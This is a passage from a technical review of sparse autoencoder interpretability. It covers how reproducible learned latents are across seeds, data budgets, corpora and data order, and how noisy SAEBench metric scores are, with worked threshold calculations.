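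Song and colleagues use an older theorem to argue that TopK SAEs can be identifiable. The argument assumes perfect reconstruction and a dictionary in which no two combinations of $k$ latents give the same output. It also requires the data to include a particular set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ activations, where $n$ is the number of latents. For 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, this number has more than 360 digits. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) guarantees full recovery for features that do not overlap and are extremely sparse, which is also a strong assumption for a language model.

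Runs can still agree when such conditions aren't met, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. TopK SAEs nearly recovered Song and colleagues' 16 synthetic directions from only 50,000 examples, although the theorem's guarantee would require about 940,000.

Even on simple data, extra latents can let different solutions reach the same loss. Tang and colleagues show that in their simplified setting, an SAE with more latents than there are features has many zero-loss solutions, some of which recover none of the true features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data made from 80 features. The latents matched the true features with a mean similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Song and colleagues call this selection ambiguity, because several latents can represent one feature about equally well. However, part of the gap arises because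 the comparison with the true features uses only the 80 best-matched latents, while the comparison between runs averages over all 160.

### Latents that share a plane

Near-independence fails when three or more directions that fire together lie in one plane. Suppose an SAE covers a plane with latents at 0°, 120° and 240°. Every point in the plane lies between two neighbouring directions, so two active latents can reproduce it exactly. Another run could reconstruct the plane equally well with latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each latent's nearest match in the other run is then 60° away, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the two runs share no latents at the usual threshold of 0.7.

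Two SAEs can have identical decoders and identical reconstruction errors and still activate different latents on the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a dictionary that has four directions in one plane, for example (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). One encoder could represent the point (1, 1) as the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another could represent it as about 0.75 times each of the other two.

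Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic activations in 32 dimensions. They used 100 features, 80 in general directions and 20 in a single plane, and summed eight of them to make each activation. They then trained TopK SAEs with different seeds. Latents for the 80 general features reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true directions almost perfectly. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25 and matched their true directions poorly.

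Rotation within the plane probably can't explain such a low figure by itself. A similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 46°, and the directions in the plane that close to any given latent take up about a quarter of the circle. If two runs each had 20 latents spread around the plane, nearly every latent in one run would match a latent in the other by chance. Many of the learned latents therefore probably point partly out of the plane and mix in other features. Even so, the subspaces these latents spanned were more similar across seeds than a random baseline.

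Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the decoder vectors of GPT-2 latents, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which the vectors spread. It was about 450 to 500 for unstable latents, or 59–65% of the model's 768 dimensions, and about 620 for stable ones. The unstable latents are therefore "low-rank" only relative to the stable ones.

The region that unstable latents occupy recurs across runs. The main directions of one run's unstable latents described another run's unstable latents almost as well as that run's own main directions did. A linear classifier trained to pick out unstable latents in one run worked about equally well in others. This is good evidence that runs with different seeds often learn different directions within a common region. Gerasimov and colleagues note that it does not show that every unstable latent arises this way.

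An SAE can represent curved shapes in even more ways. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that many concepts lie on low-dimensional curved surfaces, or manifolds, rather than along single directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the days of the week form a loop. An SAE can capture such a shape with a few latents that together span the space around it, or tile it with many latents that each respond to one stretch. Several sets of directions can span the same space, and the boundaries between tiles can vary, so Bhalla and colleagues expect different seeds to give different but equally valid results.

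They trained five SAE designs on Llama and mostly found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Many overlapping latents cover each shape, far more than its dimensions require. On a shape formed by years, some latents responded to the decade and others to the last digit. These experiments show that the ambiguity is possible in a real model. But they concern how an SAE covers a shape, so they don't show how much of the disagreement between seeds the ambiguity causes.

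### Are unstable latents just noise?

Gerasimov and colleagues measured what unstable latents contribute by setting some of them to zero. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so comparing equal numbers would have been unfair. For various values of $N$, they zeroed either $N$ stable latents or $4N$ unstable ones, with ten random draws each time. They recorded the explained variance of the resulting reconstruction, then replaced the real activation in GPT-2 with that reconstruction and measured how well the model predicted the next token.

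Removing stable latents clearly lowered explained variance, while removing four times as many unstable ones changed it only slightly. Next-token loss followed the same pattern. Unstable latents fire rarely, but the four-to-one ratio more than makes up for that, so they are evidently much less important on average. But averages over ordinary text are also insensitive to a latent that matters only in rare contexts, such as the one for US Supreme Court citations that Paulo and Belrose found in a single run.

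The unstable latents also respond to parts of words more often than the stable ones do, and to phrases less often. In descriptions written by a language model, the word "substring" appeared for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% and 32%. A typical unstable latent fires on words that start with "Tro", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone. Fragments of spelling are not obviously smooth concepts like those Bhalla and colleagues studied, so manifolds of that kind may explain only some of the instability.

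Still, weak latents are not necessarily noise, since they occupy the same region of activation space in every run and pure noise would not be expected to. Also, when Gerasimov and colleagues briefly trained an SAE initialized with latents that recur fairly often, some of the latents moved towards directions that recur less often. This suggests that the less repeatable directions help reconstruction a little.

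### A useful description or a real core?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model truly uses. In their view, researchers look for useful ways to divide the space into categories, and can divide each category further. Their main evidence is that each run misses interpretable latents found by other runs. If they are right, the question of which run has the correct latents may have no answer.

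Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest case for a real core in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ "atomic" features, that any $2K$ of the feature directions are close to independent, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer active latents per input. A dictionary with fewer latents in total would need at least twice as many active ones on some inputs.

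In their analogy, someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could invent one word for the pair, but would then need a second word, "no sidewalk", to describe a tree on its own. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient. The theory also predicts that SAEs find the most common features first and keep them as width increases.

Peng and colleagues tested this prediction on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 latents. Of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% in one model and 69% in the other had a partner with similarity above 0.7 in all five wider SAEs. More common latents were more likely to persist. If wider SAEs only cut the same space into finer pieces, far fewer directions should have persisted. However, the comparison varies width as well as the seed, and embeddings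 of whole texts may behave differently from the token activations used in most SAE studies.

Gerasimov and colleagues' control on a GPT-2 with random weights gives more direct evidence for a real core of stable latents. Unstable latents dominated in the random model over a wide range of similarity thresholds, so the stable latents in the trained model must reflect something it learned. This does not prove that GPT-2 computes with those exact directions, since all the runs share one objective and could share its biases.

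The two views can be reconciled, because Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem requires near-independent directions, and features that share a plane violate that assumption. A network could therefore have many features that every run recovers and others for which the choice of directions is arbitrary. The evidence for a repeatable core is strong. The evidence that all other features reflect arbitrary choices of direction is weaker, because the shared region in GPT-2 is so large and some runs may have got stuck during training.

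Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement is unlikely on real data, but argue that even a merely useful decomposition is more useful when its parts recur across runs. In their results on Pythia-160M, matched latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times, so a single run is least reliable for rare features. Groups of latents may be a better unit of comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that broad clusters of meaning may be more consistent than single latents. Decoder similarity may not be enough to find such groups, because Bhalla and colleagues found that latents belonging to one manifold need not point in similar directions, and that looking at which latents fire together was a better guide.

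### What this means for scores

Two runs can have nearly the same explained variance and loss recovered even when many of their latents differ, because stable latents account for most of the reconstruction and different sets of directions can reconstruct the rest about equally well. Their mean autointerp scores can also be close if both runs have a similar mix of latents that are easy and hard to describe.

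Metrics that rely on a few latents are more sensitive to which latents a run finds. In the plane with three latents, suppose that some property of a text always adds the direction at 0°. One run has a latent for that direction. The other has to combine its latents at 60° and 300°, which add up to the same direction but also fire on other things. A probe restricted to one latent would probably do better on the first run, while a probe with two latents could do equally well on both. Sparse probing with a small $k$, SCR and TPP all rely on a few selected latents. Averaging over many tasks helps, because a run that lacks a convenient latent for one property may have one for another, but it doesn't help with a claim about one particular latent.

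## What do the amount, choice and order of training data change?

Most seed studies train every run on the same data, so only the initial weights differ. Published SAEs are rarely this comparable because different groups train on different amounts and kinds of text, so a difference in performance between two designs could come from the data.

### Scores level off before latents do

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on the language models Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. Their reference SAEs used 500 million tokens. To train on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, they kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the language model's activations.

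With 5 million training tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference. On Gemma, the reference SAEs beat the 5-million-token ones on loss recovered by an average of 0.005 for ReLU and 0.007 for BatchTopK. Such small gaps can still be large relative to the loss left unrecovered. One BatchTopK SAE on Qwen scored 0.984 with 5 million tokens and 0.989 with 500 million, so about 45% more of the loss was unrecovered with 5 million. Braun and colleagues measured the added loss directly on GPT-2 and found that about 51 million tokens were clearly too few for a standard SAE, but that results barely changed between about 200 million and 800 million.

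The latents took longer to settle. Ghosh and colleagues matched each smaller run to its reference under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, which tests both encoder and decoder vectors. These are the percentages of latents that passed:

| Model | Design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
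| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |

The trend is the same in every row, but the percentages are hard to interpret, partly because Ghosh and colleagues compare each smaller run with a single reference run. We therefore don't know what percentage of latents two 500-million-token runs would share. If they shared 40%, 29% would be quite close to the ceiling.

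The runs also seem to have started from the same initial weights. Of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, two have the same position in both dictionaries (latent 2782 matches latent 2782, and 1507 matches 1507). If the runs had started independently, each such match would have a chance of about one in 16,000 or less. A shared start tends to raise the number of matches, so independent runs would probably agree less than those in the table. The shared start may also explain why the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents on Gemma at 5 million tokens, although only 2.2% passed the strict rule.

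The effect of the amount of data may be mixed up with the effect of training length. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed and used each selected activation once. With batches of 2,048 activations, these can't both be true, since 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If the smallest runs stopped after about 2,400 steps, they ended before the sparsity penalty finished its 5,000-step warm-up.

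Some separate evidence suggests that the variety of the data matters. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts latents with a partner above 0.9 in another run, a much stricter threshold than 0.7. SAEs with 16,384 latents reached an overlap of 19.8% between seeds after 200 million activations, while SAEs of the same size that made many passes over only 12,288 activations reached 0.004%. The second case is extreme because there were fewer activations than latents, so an SAE could nearly memorise its data. But with 2,048 latents, the overlap on the small sample was also only 0.34%, compared with 30.7% after about 100 million activations.

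### More data does not raise every score

Ghosh and colleagues also ran the SAEBench metrics, and many did not improve steadily with the budget. They tested the differences on Gemma with a paired t-test. For each configuration, meaning one combination of width and sparsity setting, they subtracted the smaller run's score from the reference score. With $\bar\Delta$ for the mean of these differences, $s$ for their standard deviation and $n$ for the number of configurations, the test statistic is

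$$t = \frac{\bar\Delta}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Across 12 ReLU configurations, the reference SAEs beat SAEs trained on 5 million tokens by 0.020 on autointerp and 0.018 on sparse probing, but did worse on absorption by 0.098. The autointerp and sparse probing differences were statistically significant, but they were no longer significant when the reference SAEs were compared with SAEs trained on 50 million tokens.

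BatchTopK had only four configurations, so the mean difference had to exceed about 1.6 standard deviations to be significant, compared with 0.64 for ReLU. On SCR, the 5-million-token SAEs scored 0.055 higher than the reference (p = 0.17). A difference of that size could affect a ranking, but the test was too weak to show whether it was real.

The test also provides little evidence about training noise. Each score appears to come from one training run, and the repeats in the test are different configurations, not different seeds. If all 12 ReLU configurations shared an unusually good or bad sample of data, the test would count the effect of that sample as 12 pieces of evidence. A low p-value therefore means that an effect was consistent across configurations, but it might not recur with a new seed.

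For rankings, the more important question is whether a change of budget affects all designs equally. On Qwen it did not. These are the SCR scores of three designs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 85 to 88, with 20 latents zeroed:

| Design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.282 | 0.264 | 0.258 | 0.180 |
| JumpReLU | 0.336 | 0.270 | 0.257 | 0.206 |
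| Matryoshka | 0.290 | 0.268 | 0.365 | 0.372 |

JumpReLU leads at 5 million tokens, all three designs are nearly tied at 25 million, and Matryoshka leads clearly from 50 million on. Training noise could account for some of this, since each design was apparently trained only once at each token count. Still, ranking the designs on a small budget would have produced a different winner than ranking them on the full budget.

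### Would enough data make runs agree?

Ghosh and colleagues prove that it would, under certain assumptions. Their theorem compares an SAE trained on $N$ activations with one trained on a random fraction $q$ of them. It measures the distance between the two decoders after the best possible reordering of latents:

$$d_D(\theta, \theta') = \min_P \lVert \bar D(\theta) - \bar D(\theta')P \rVert_F$$

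Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of the two SAEs, $\bar D$ is a decoder with every latent scaled to length one, and $P$ reorders the latents. As $N$ grows with $q$ fixed, this distance tends to zero, and so does the same distance between the encoders. The theorem needs four assumptions:

- Common objective. Both runs use the same design, preprocessing and loss, and give the same weight to each kind of activation.
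- Statistical consistency. The average loss on the sample approaches the average loss over all possible activations, uniformly across all settings of the SAE's weights.
- Successful optimisation. Training gets ever closer to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
- Identifiability. All SAEs with the lowest true loss have the same latents up to order, and any clearly different dictionary has a clearly higher loss.

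To prove this, let $a$ be the largest gap between the sample loss and the true loss, and $\eta$ the amount by which training misses the best sample loss. The trained SAE's true loss is then at most $2a + \eta$ above the minimum. Both terms shrink as the data grows, so the true losses of both SAEs approach the minimum. By identifiability, only one dictionary attains that minimum, so both SAEs approach the same dictionary.

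Of the theorem's assumptions, real SAEs are most likely to violate identifiability, for instance where several features share a plane. Two perfectly trained SAEs could then disagree no matter how much data they had. The third assumption fails if some runs get stuck in local optima. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so a researcher can't use it to determine whether 50 million tokens are enough.

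### Choosing activations for variety

A random sample contains many near-duplicates, because common words produce similar activations. Ghosh and colleagues therefore tried farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already picked. At 5 million tokens on Gemma, the selected activations were on average 29% longer than those in the full stream, whereas random sampling left the average length unchanged. Farthest-point sampling also violates the theorem's first assumption, because it gives unusual activations more weight.

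Each method scored better on different metrics. Averaged over configurations on Gemma, farthest-point sampling lowered loss recovered by 0.005 to 0.023 and SCR by 0.037 to 0.090, but raised the autointerp score by 0.006 to 0.027. Across all models, designs and budgets, it had the higher autointerp score in 79% of matched comparisons.

That percentage counts wins of any size, and each comparison appears to be between just two training runs. Many of the wins may be small, since the average gain for ReLU on Gemma was at most 0.014, not much more than the 0.008 by which a Gemma Scope SAE's score changed when Chanin rescored it.

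Sparsity may explain part of the effect. On Qwen with 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK SAE trained with $k = 80$ had an L0 of 86 after random sampling and 63 after farthest-point sampling. Sparser SAEs tended to get better descriptions in the same experiments. Among the Qwen references, SAEs with an L0 near 87 scored 0.028 to 0.044 higher on autointerp than SAEs of the same design with an L0 near 175. A comparison at equal L0 would show how much of the gain comes from the choice of activations.

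### Training on different text

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that SAEs become less repeatable when they train on text unlike what the language model has learned. To ensure the text suited each model, they had the model generate it from only the start-of-document marker. They trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on different corpora, using two seeds per corpus, and counted the latents whose decoder vectors matched at 0.7 or more.

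On Pythia-2.8B, the two runs shared more latents when trained on the model's own text (29%) than on instruction data, which consists of tasks and answers. They shared 22% on each of two instruction collections and 13% on a third, FLAN. On Pythia-1.4B, however, they shared 71% on the model's own text and on each of the first two collections, and only FLAN was lower, at 61%.

The idea mostly failed when tested against ordinary web text. Cho and colleagues compared the models' own text with two web collections, the Pile and FineWeb, on five models. The models' own text never gave the highest overlap, and it gave higher overlap than FineWeb only on GPT-2. For any one model, the choice of corpus changed the overlap by at most about four percentage points. Each overlap comes from a single pair of runs, so gaps this small could be noise. Overlap varied far more between models, from about 10% on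 Llama 3.1 8B to more than 55% on Llama 3.2 1B, though the SAE settings also differed between models.

A corpus that makes latents more repeatable does not always give better scores. Cho and colleagues also trained probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, and the SAEs trained on a model's own text did best in 12 of 18 cases despite their lower overlap.

Corpus choice matters more when a task depends on something rare in web text. The Alignment Forum post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* studies the refusal direction, a direction in activation space linked to a chatbot declining a request. On a small Qwen chat model, SAEs trained on the Pile could not rebuild this direction from a few interpretable latents. SAEs trained on chat data rebuilt it better, and their latents were more useful for steering refusals. A benchmark built around refusal could therefore rank a weaker design first just because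 its SAE was trained on conversations.

Measuring the effect of the training text requires keeping everything else the same, including the SAE's design. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) describes JumpReLU SAEs trained with identical settings on 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia, either all in English or spread evenly over 21 languages. Repeating each run with several seeds would separate the effect of the corpus from training noise.

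### Changing only the order

In this literature, "a different seed" can mean different initial weights, a different order of the data, a different sample of text, or several of these at once. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) sorted some of the main studies by what they varied. They also checked the code of Song and colleagues and found that all runs received the same batches and differed only in their initial weights. By contrast, *Archetypal SAE* (2025), which they criticise, proposes a design that builds latents from cluster centres of the data, and every run of that design began with the same decoder.

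| Study | Initial weights | Data order |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | varied | fixed |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | varied | fixed |
| Song and colleagues | varied | fixed |
| Braun and colleagues | varied | varied, along with the sample of text |
| *Archetypal SAE*, new design | same decoder, different encoders | varied |

None of these studies isolates data order. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists data order among the causes of instability, but the study it cites for this, by Paulo and Belrose, kept the order fixed.

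*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* directly compares two SAEs that started from identical weights and saw the data in different orders. Their overlap, at the strict threshold of 0.9, fell from 100% to 30% after about 200 million activations. Overlap between runs with different initial weights rose to 19.8%, averaged over 15 pairs. Changing only the order thus separated most of the latents in this pair and left its overlap only about ten percentage points above that of runs with different initial weights. One pair at one layer isn't enough to tell how typical this is.

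Brzozowski and Chung provide a less direct check. They gave two ordinary TopK SAEs the same starting decoder, made of cluster centres, and measured the mean distance (one minus cosine similarity) between matched latents at the end of training. The distance was 0.112 on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.200 for random starts, and 0.068 on an image model, compared with 0.433. A shared start therefore removed less than half of the disagreement in the language model and most of it in the image model. Data order may not explain the remaining disagreement, because the encoders may have started from different weights.

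If data order matters as much as the single direct comparison suggests, studies that keep it fixed probably overstate how well two fully independent runs would agree. These comparisons all concern latents, and the separate effect of data order on benchmark scores has not been measured.

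## How much does a score move when the same dictionary is scored again?

To measure scoring noise, Chanin ran each SAEBench metric five times with different seeds on one published SAE, the Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Chanin also disabled the benchmark's activation cache so that no run could reuse another run's data.

Some metrics varied much more than others. In this table, the number after SCR or TPP is how many latents the benchmark zeroes. The last column is the smallest score gap between two SAEs, each scored once, that scoring noise alone would rarely produce.

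| Metric | CV | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.2% | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.2% | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.3% | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.5% | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 1.2% | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause | 2.8% | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
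| SCR, 10 | 4.4% | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 | 6.2% | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 | 23% | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The CV can be a poor guide to the minimum reliable difference, which depends only on the standard deviation. RAVEL cause has a lower CV than SCR with 10 latents zeroed, but its minimum reliable difference is more than twice as large.

### Calculating the minimum reliable difference

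Suppose a researcher scores SAE A and SAE B once each and subtracts one score from the other. Each score has a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. If the errors are independent, their variances add, even though the scores are subtracted:

$$\text{Var}(\Delta) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$$

The standard deviation of the difference is therefore $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. If the errors are normally distributed and the two SAEs have the same true score, 95% of differences will lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, or $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma$. *Repeatability of anterior segment measurements by optical coherence tomography*, a study of eye scans, uses the same rule to calculate how far apart two measurements of one person are likely to be.

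This threshold would be right if we knew $\sigma$. Chanin had only an estimate of it, $s$, from five scores, and five scores can happen to lie unusually close together. The t-distribution allows for this. With five scores it has four degrees of freedom, and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.776 (its closeness to the 2.77 above is a coincidence). The minimum reliable difference is then

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.776 \times 1.414 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

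Suppose two SAEs score 0.800 and 0.805 on sae-probes at $k = 5$. The standard deviation is 0.002, so the gap of 0.005 is below the threshold of 0.008. Two SAEs with the same true score would differ by at least 0.005 about 15% of the time.

Now suppose they score 0.35 and 0.40 on SCR with 500 latents zeroed. This gap is ten times as large, but it is still below the threshold of 0.086. SAEs with the same true score would differ by 0.05 or more about 18% of the time. Even if Chanin's standard deviations were exactly right, so that the multiplier was 2.77, neither gap would be large enough. One SAE may still be better than the other, but one score each isn't enough to show it.

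A similar calculation applies to the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, whose published autointerp score of 0.828 was 0.008 above the mean of Chanin's five runs. The difference between one score and a mean of five has variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/5$, which gives a threshold of about $3.04\,s$, or 0.009. The gap is just below this threshold, so scoring noise could explain it. Chanin describes all the differences from the published scores as well within one standard deviation, but this one is more than two and a half standard deviations.

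### Why some metrics are steadier

Averaging over more tasks reduces noise. The sae-probes metric covers 113 datasets, while SCR and TPP use two each. Chanin contrasts the 113 with the five datasets of ordinary sparse probing, but those five supply 35 tasks. If every task had an independent error of the same size, going from 35 tasks to 113 would reduce the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{113/35} \approx 1.8$. This roughly matches the results at $k = 5$, where the standard deviation is 0.003 for ordinary sparse probing and 0.002 for sae-probes.

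At $k = 1$ the difference is much larger, 0.009 against 0.001. Even if each of the five datasets counted as only one independent task, the expected factor would be just 4.8. One possible reason is that sparse probing at $k = 1$ uses only the latent whose average activation differs most between the two classes. When two latents are almost tied, a new sample of texts can change which one the benchmark picks. With five latents, the probe would probably include both. The noise falls as $k$ rises on this SAE, but not on all the others Chanin tested, so this is at most part of the explanation.

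The probes also differ. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the source of sae-probes, uses cross-validation to choose among ten settings for each probe, so the result depends less on any one setting. The test sets are larger too, averaging 1,945 examples compared with 1,000 in ordinary sparse probing. Chanin attributes the steadiness of sae-probes to the number of datasets and the tuned probes. Because the two metrics differ in both the number of datasets and the tuning, comparing them can't show how much each contributes.

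SCR is noisier partly because of how it turns accuracies into a score. Karvonen and colleagues define it as

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of the biased probe, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the benchmark zeroes the chosen latents, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended label. If these are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, the score is 0.10/0.30, or 0.33. An error of 0.01 in $A_{\text{abl}}$ would move the score by 0.033, because the formula divides by 0.30. Errors in the other two accuracies also affect the score.

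TPP has the highest CVs mainly because its scores are close to zero. The standard deviation was 0.010 with either 10 or 500 latents zeroed, but the mean was 0.025 with 10 and 0.345 with 500, so the CV fell from 39% to 2.8%. With 10 latents zeroed, the minimum reliable difference is about 0.039, which is larger than the mean score, so this SAE could not be reliably ranked above one that scored zero.

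The CV understates the noise in accuracies because they are rarely near zero. Chanin gave the 16,384-latent Gemma Scope SAE random weights, adjusted it to the same sparsity and scored it on a reduced version of the benchmark with three seeds. The random SAE still scored 0.744 on sparse probing at $k = 5$, compared with 0.858 for the trained SAE. The noise of 0.004 is about 0.5% of the trained SAE's score but 3.5% of its lead over the random one. As a share of the trained SAE's lead, the noise is about 1% for RAVEL disentangle, 12% for SCR and 66% for TPP, the last two with 10 latents zeroed. Sparse probing is still steadier than SCR or TPP on this measure, but by less than when noise is measured by CV.

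The RAVEL disentangle score is steady for a different reason. It averages the cause and isolation scores, which had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but the measured value was 0.001, so the errors must have cancelled almost completely. This is probably because the benchmark trains one mask to choose which latents to alter. A mask that selects more latents changes the intended fact more often but also disturbs other facts, which raises the cause score and lowers the isolation score. Reporting only the cause score therefore gives a much noisier result.

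A metric whose score barely changes on rescoring can still fail to detect serious faults. Chanin shuffled the decoder vectors of the same SAE, so that each latent contributed the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The shuffled SAE's sparse probing score was 0.857, almost the same as the intact SAE's, and its autointerp score did not change, because neither metric uses the decoder. Its RAVEL disentangle score, which does depend on the decoder, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

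### Do the thresholds apply to other SAEs?

Chanin repeated the experiment on three more SAEs: the narrower one from Gemma Scope and two with about 32,000 latents, one trained on GPT-2 and the other on Llama 3.1 8B. These are the standard deviations over five seeds:

| Metric | Gemma, 65k | Gemma, 16k | GPT-2, 32k | Llama, 32k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
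| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| SCR, 10 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| SCR, 500 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.060 | 0.007 |
| TPP, 50 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

Chanin writes that the noise varies up to about twofold between SAEs, which holds for SCR with 10 latents zeroed. But the largest standard deviation is more than eight times the smallest for SCR with 500 latents zeroed and for TPP with 50 zeroed. On SCR with 500 zeroed, a gap of 0.05 would exceed the threshold for the Llama SAE, which is about 0.028. The threshold for the GPT-2 SAE would be about 0.24, which is higher than that SAE's average score.

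Some of this variation comes from having only five scores per SAE. With so few, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. If two SAEs were equally noisy, their estimates would still differ by more than a factor of three about one time in 20. A twofold difference in the table is therefore weak evidence that one SAE is noisier than another, but an eightfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

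For a careful comparison, Chanin recommends calculating the threshold from the standard deviation of scores for the SAE in question. This takes fairly little time and money. The whole experiment, with four SAEs and five seeds, took about 40 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, and cost about $30 in fees for the language-model judge. According to *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the guide to SAE Bench's software, scoring a 16,384-latent SAE once on a consumer GPU takes from two minutes for TPP to 45 for RAVEL, plus set-up.

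The formula also assumes that the two SAEs' errors are independent. If a researcher scores both SAEs with the same seed, both may be tested on the same texts, and an unusually easy sample would then raise both scores. If the errors have correlation $r$, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$. A correlation of 0.5 would lower the sae-probes threshold from 0.008 to about 0.006. To find the right threshold, a researcher could score both SAEs with each of several seeds and calculate the standard deviation of the differences.

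Scores from different papers can vary in ways that reseeding doesn't capture. The eye-scan study separates repeatability, where the equipment and operator stay the same, from reproducibility, where they can change. Chanin measured something close to repeatability. SAE Bench advises using the same batch size for every SAE in a comparison, because some steps, such as training a mask, can give slightly different results when the batch size changes.

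The 5% error rate applies to one comparison at a time. Ranking seven designs means comparing 21 pairs, so even if all seven had the same true score, we would expect about one pair to differ by more than the threshold by chance.

Finally, the threshold covers scoring noise only. A large enough gap is good evidence that two particular SAEs score differently, but not that their architectures do, because another training run of either design might have scored higher or lower. For a claim about architectures, the variance of the difference has to include both kinds of noise:

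$$\text{Var}(\Delta) = 2\,(\sigma_{\text{scoring}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{training}}^2)$$

If training noise were as large as scoring noise, the sae-probes threshold would rise from 0.008 to about 0.011. Scoring the same two SAEs more times and averaging the results would reduce only the scoring noise.

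## How far do language-model judgements of latents depend on the evaluation sample?

When Chanin rescored an SAE with new seeds, its average autointerp score barely changed. But those seeds changed only the random draws within one benchmark, not the corpus or the language models that write and test the descriptions, and both often differ between papers. The scores of individual latents can also change a lot even when the average over 1,000 latents does not.

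In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how such choices affect scores on two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B.

### Four ways to test a description

They sampled enough latents to get about 250 that fired on the evaluation corpus, normally 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from the Pile. For each latent, they collected the ten passages with the strongest activations. As in SAEBench, one language model (the explainer) described the latent from these passages and another (the judge) tested the description, here in four ways:

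- Simulation. The judge predicts how strongly the latent will fire, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- Detection. The judge decides which of 20 passages fit the description. Ten of them activate the latent and ten do not. The score is the average of the share of activating passages it accepts and the share of the others it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5.
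- Fuzzing. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. The scale is the same as for detection.
- Purity. The judge rates how clearly each passage expresses the description. The score is high if the passages that clearly express it are also the ones with the strongest activations.

SAEBench's autointerp is a form of detection. With 20 passages, a detection score can change only in steps of 0.05. Simulation may be even less precise for a single latent. The paper describes predictions for every token, but the prompt it prints calls for one number per passage, so each correlation may be computed from only a few numbers.

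### How repeatable is one latent's score?

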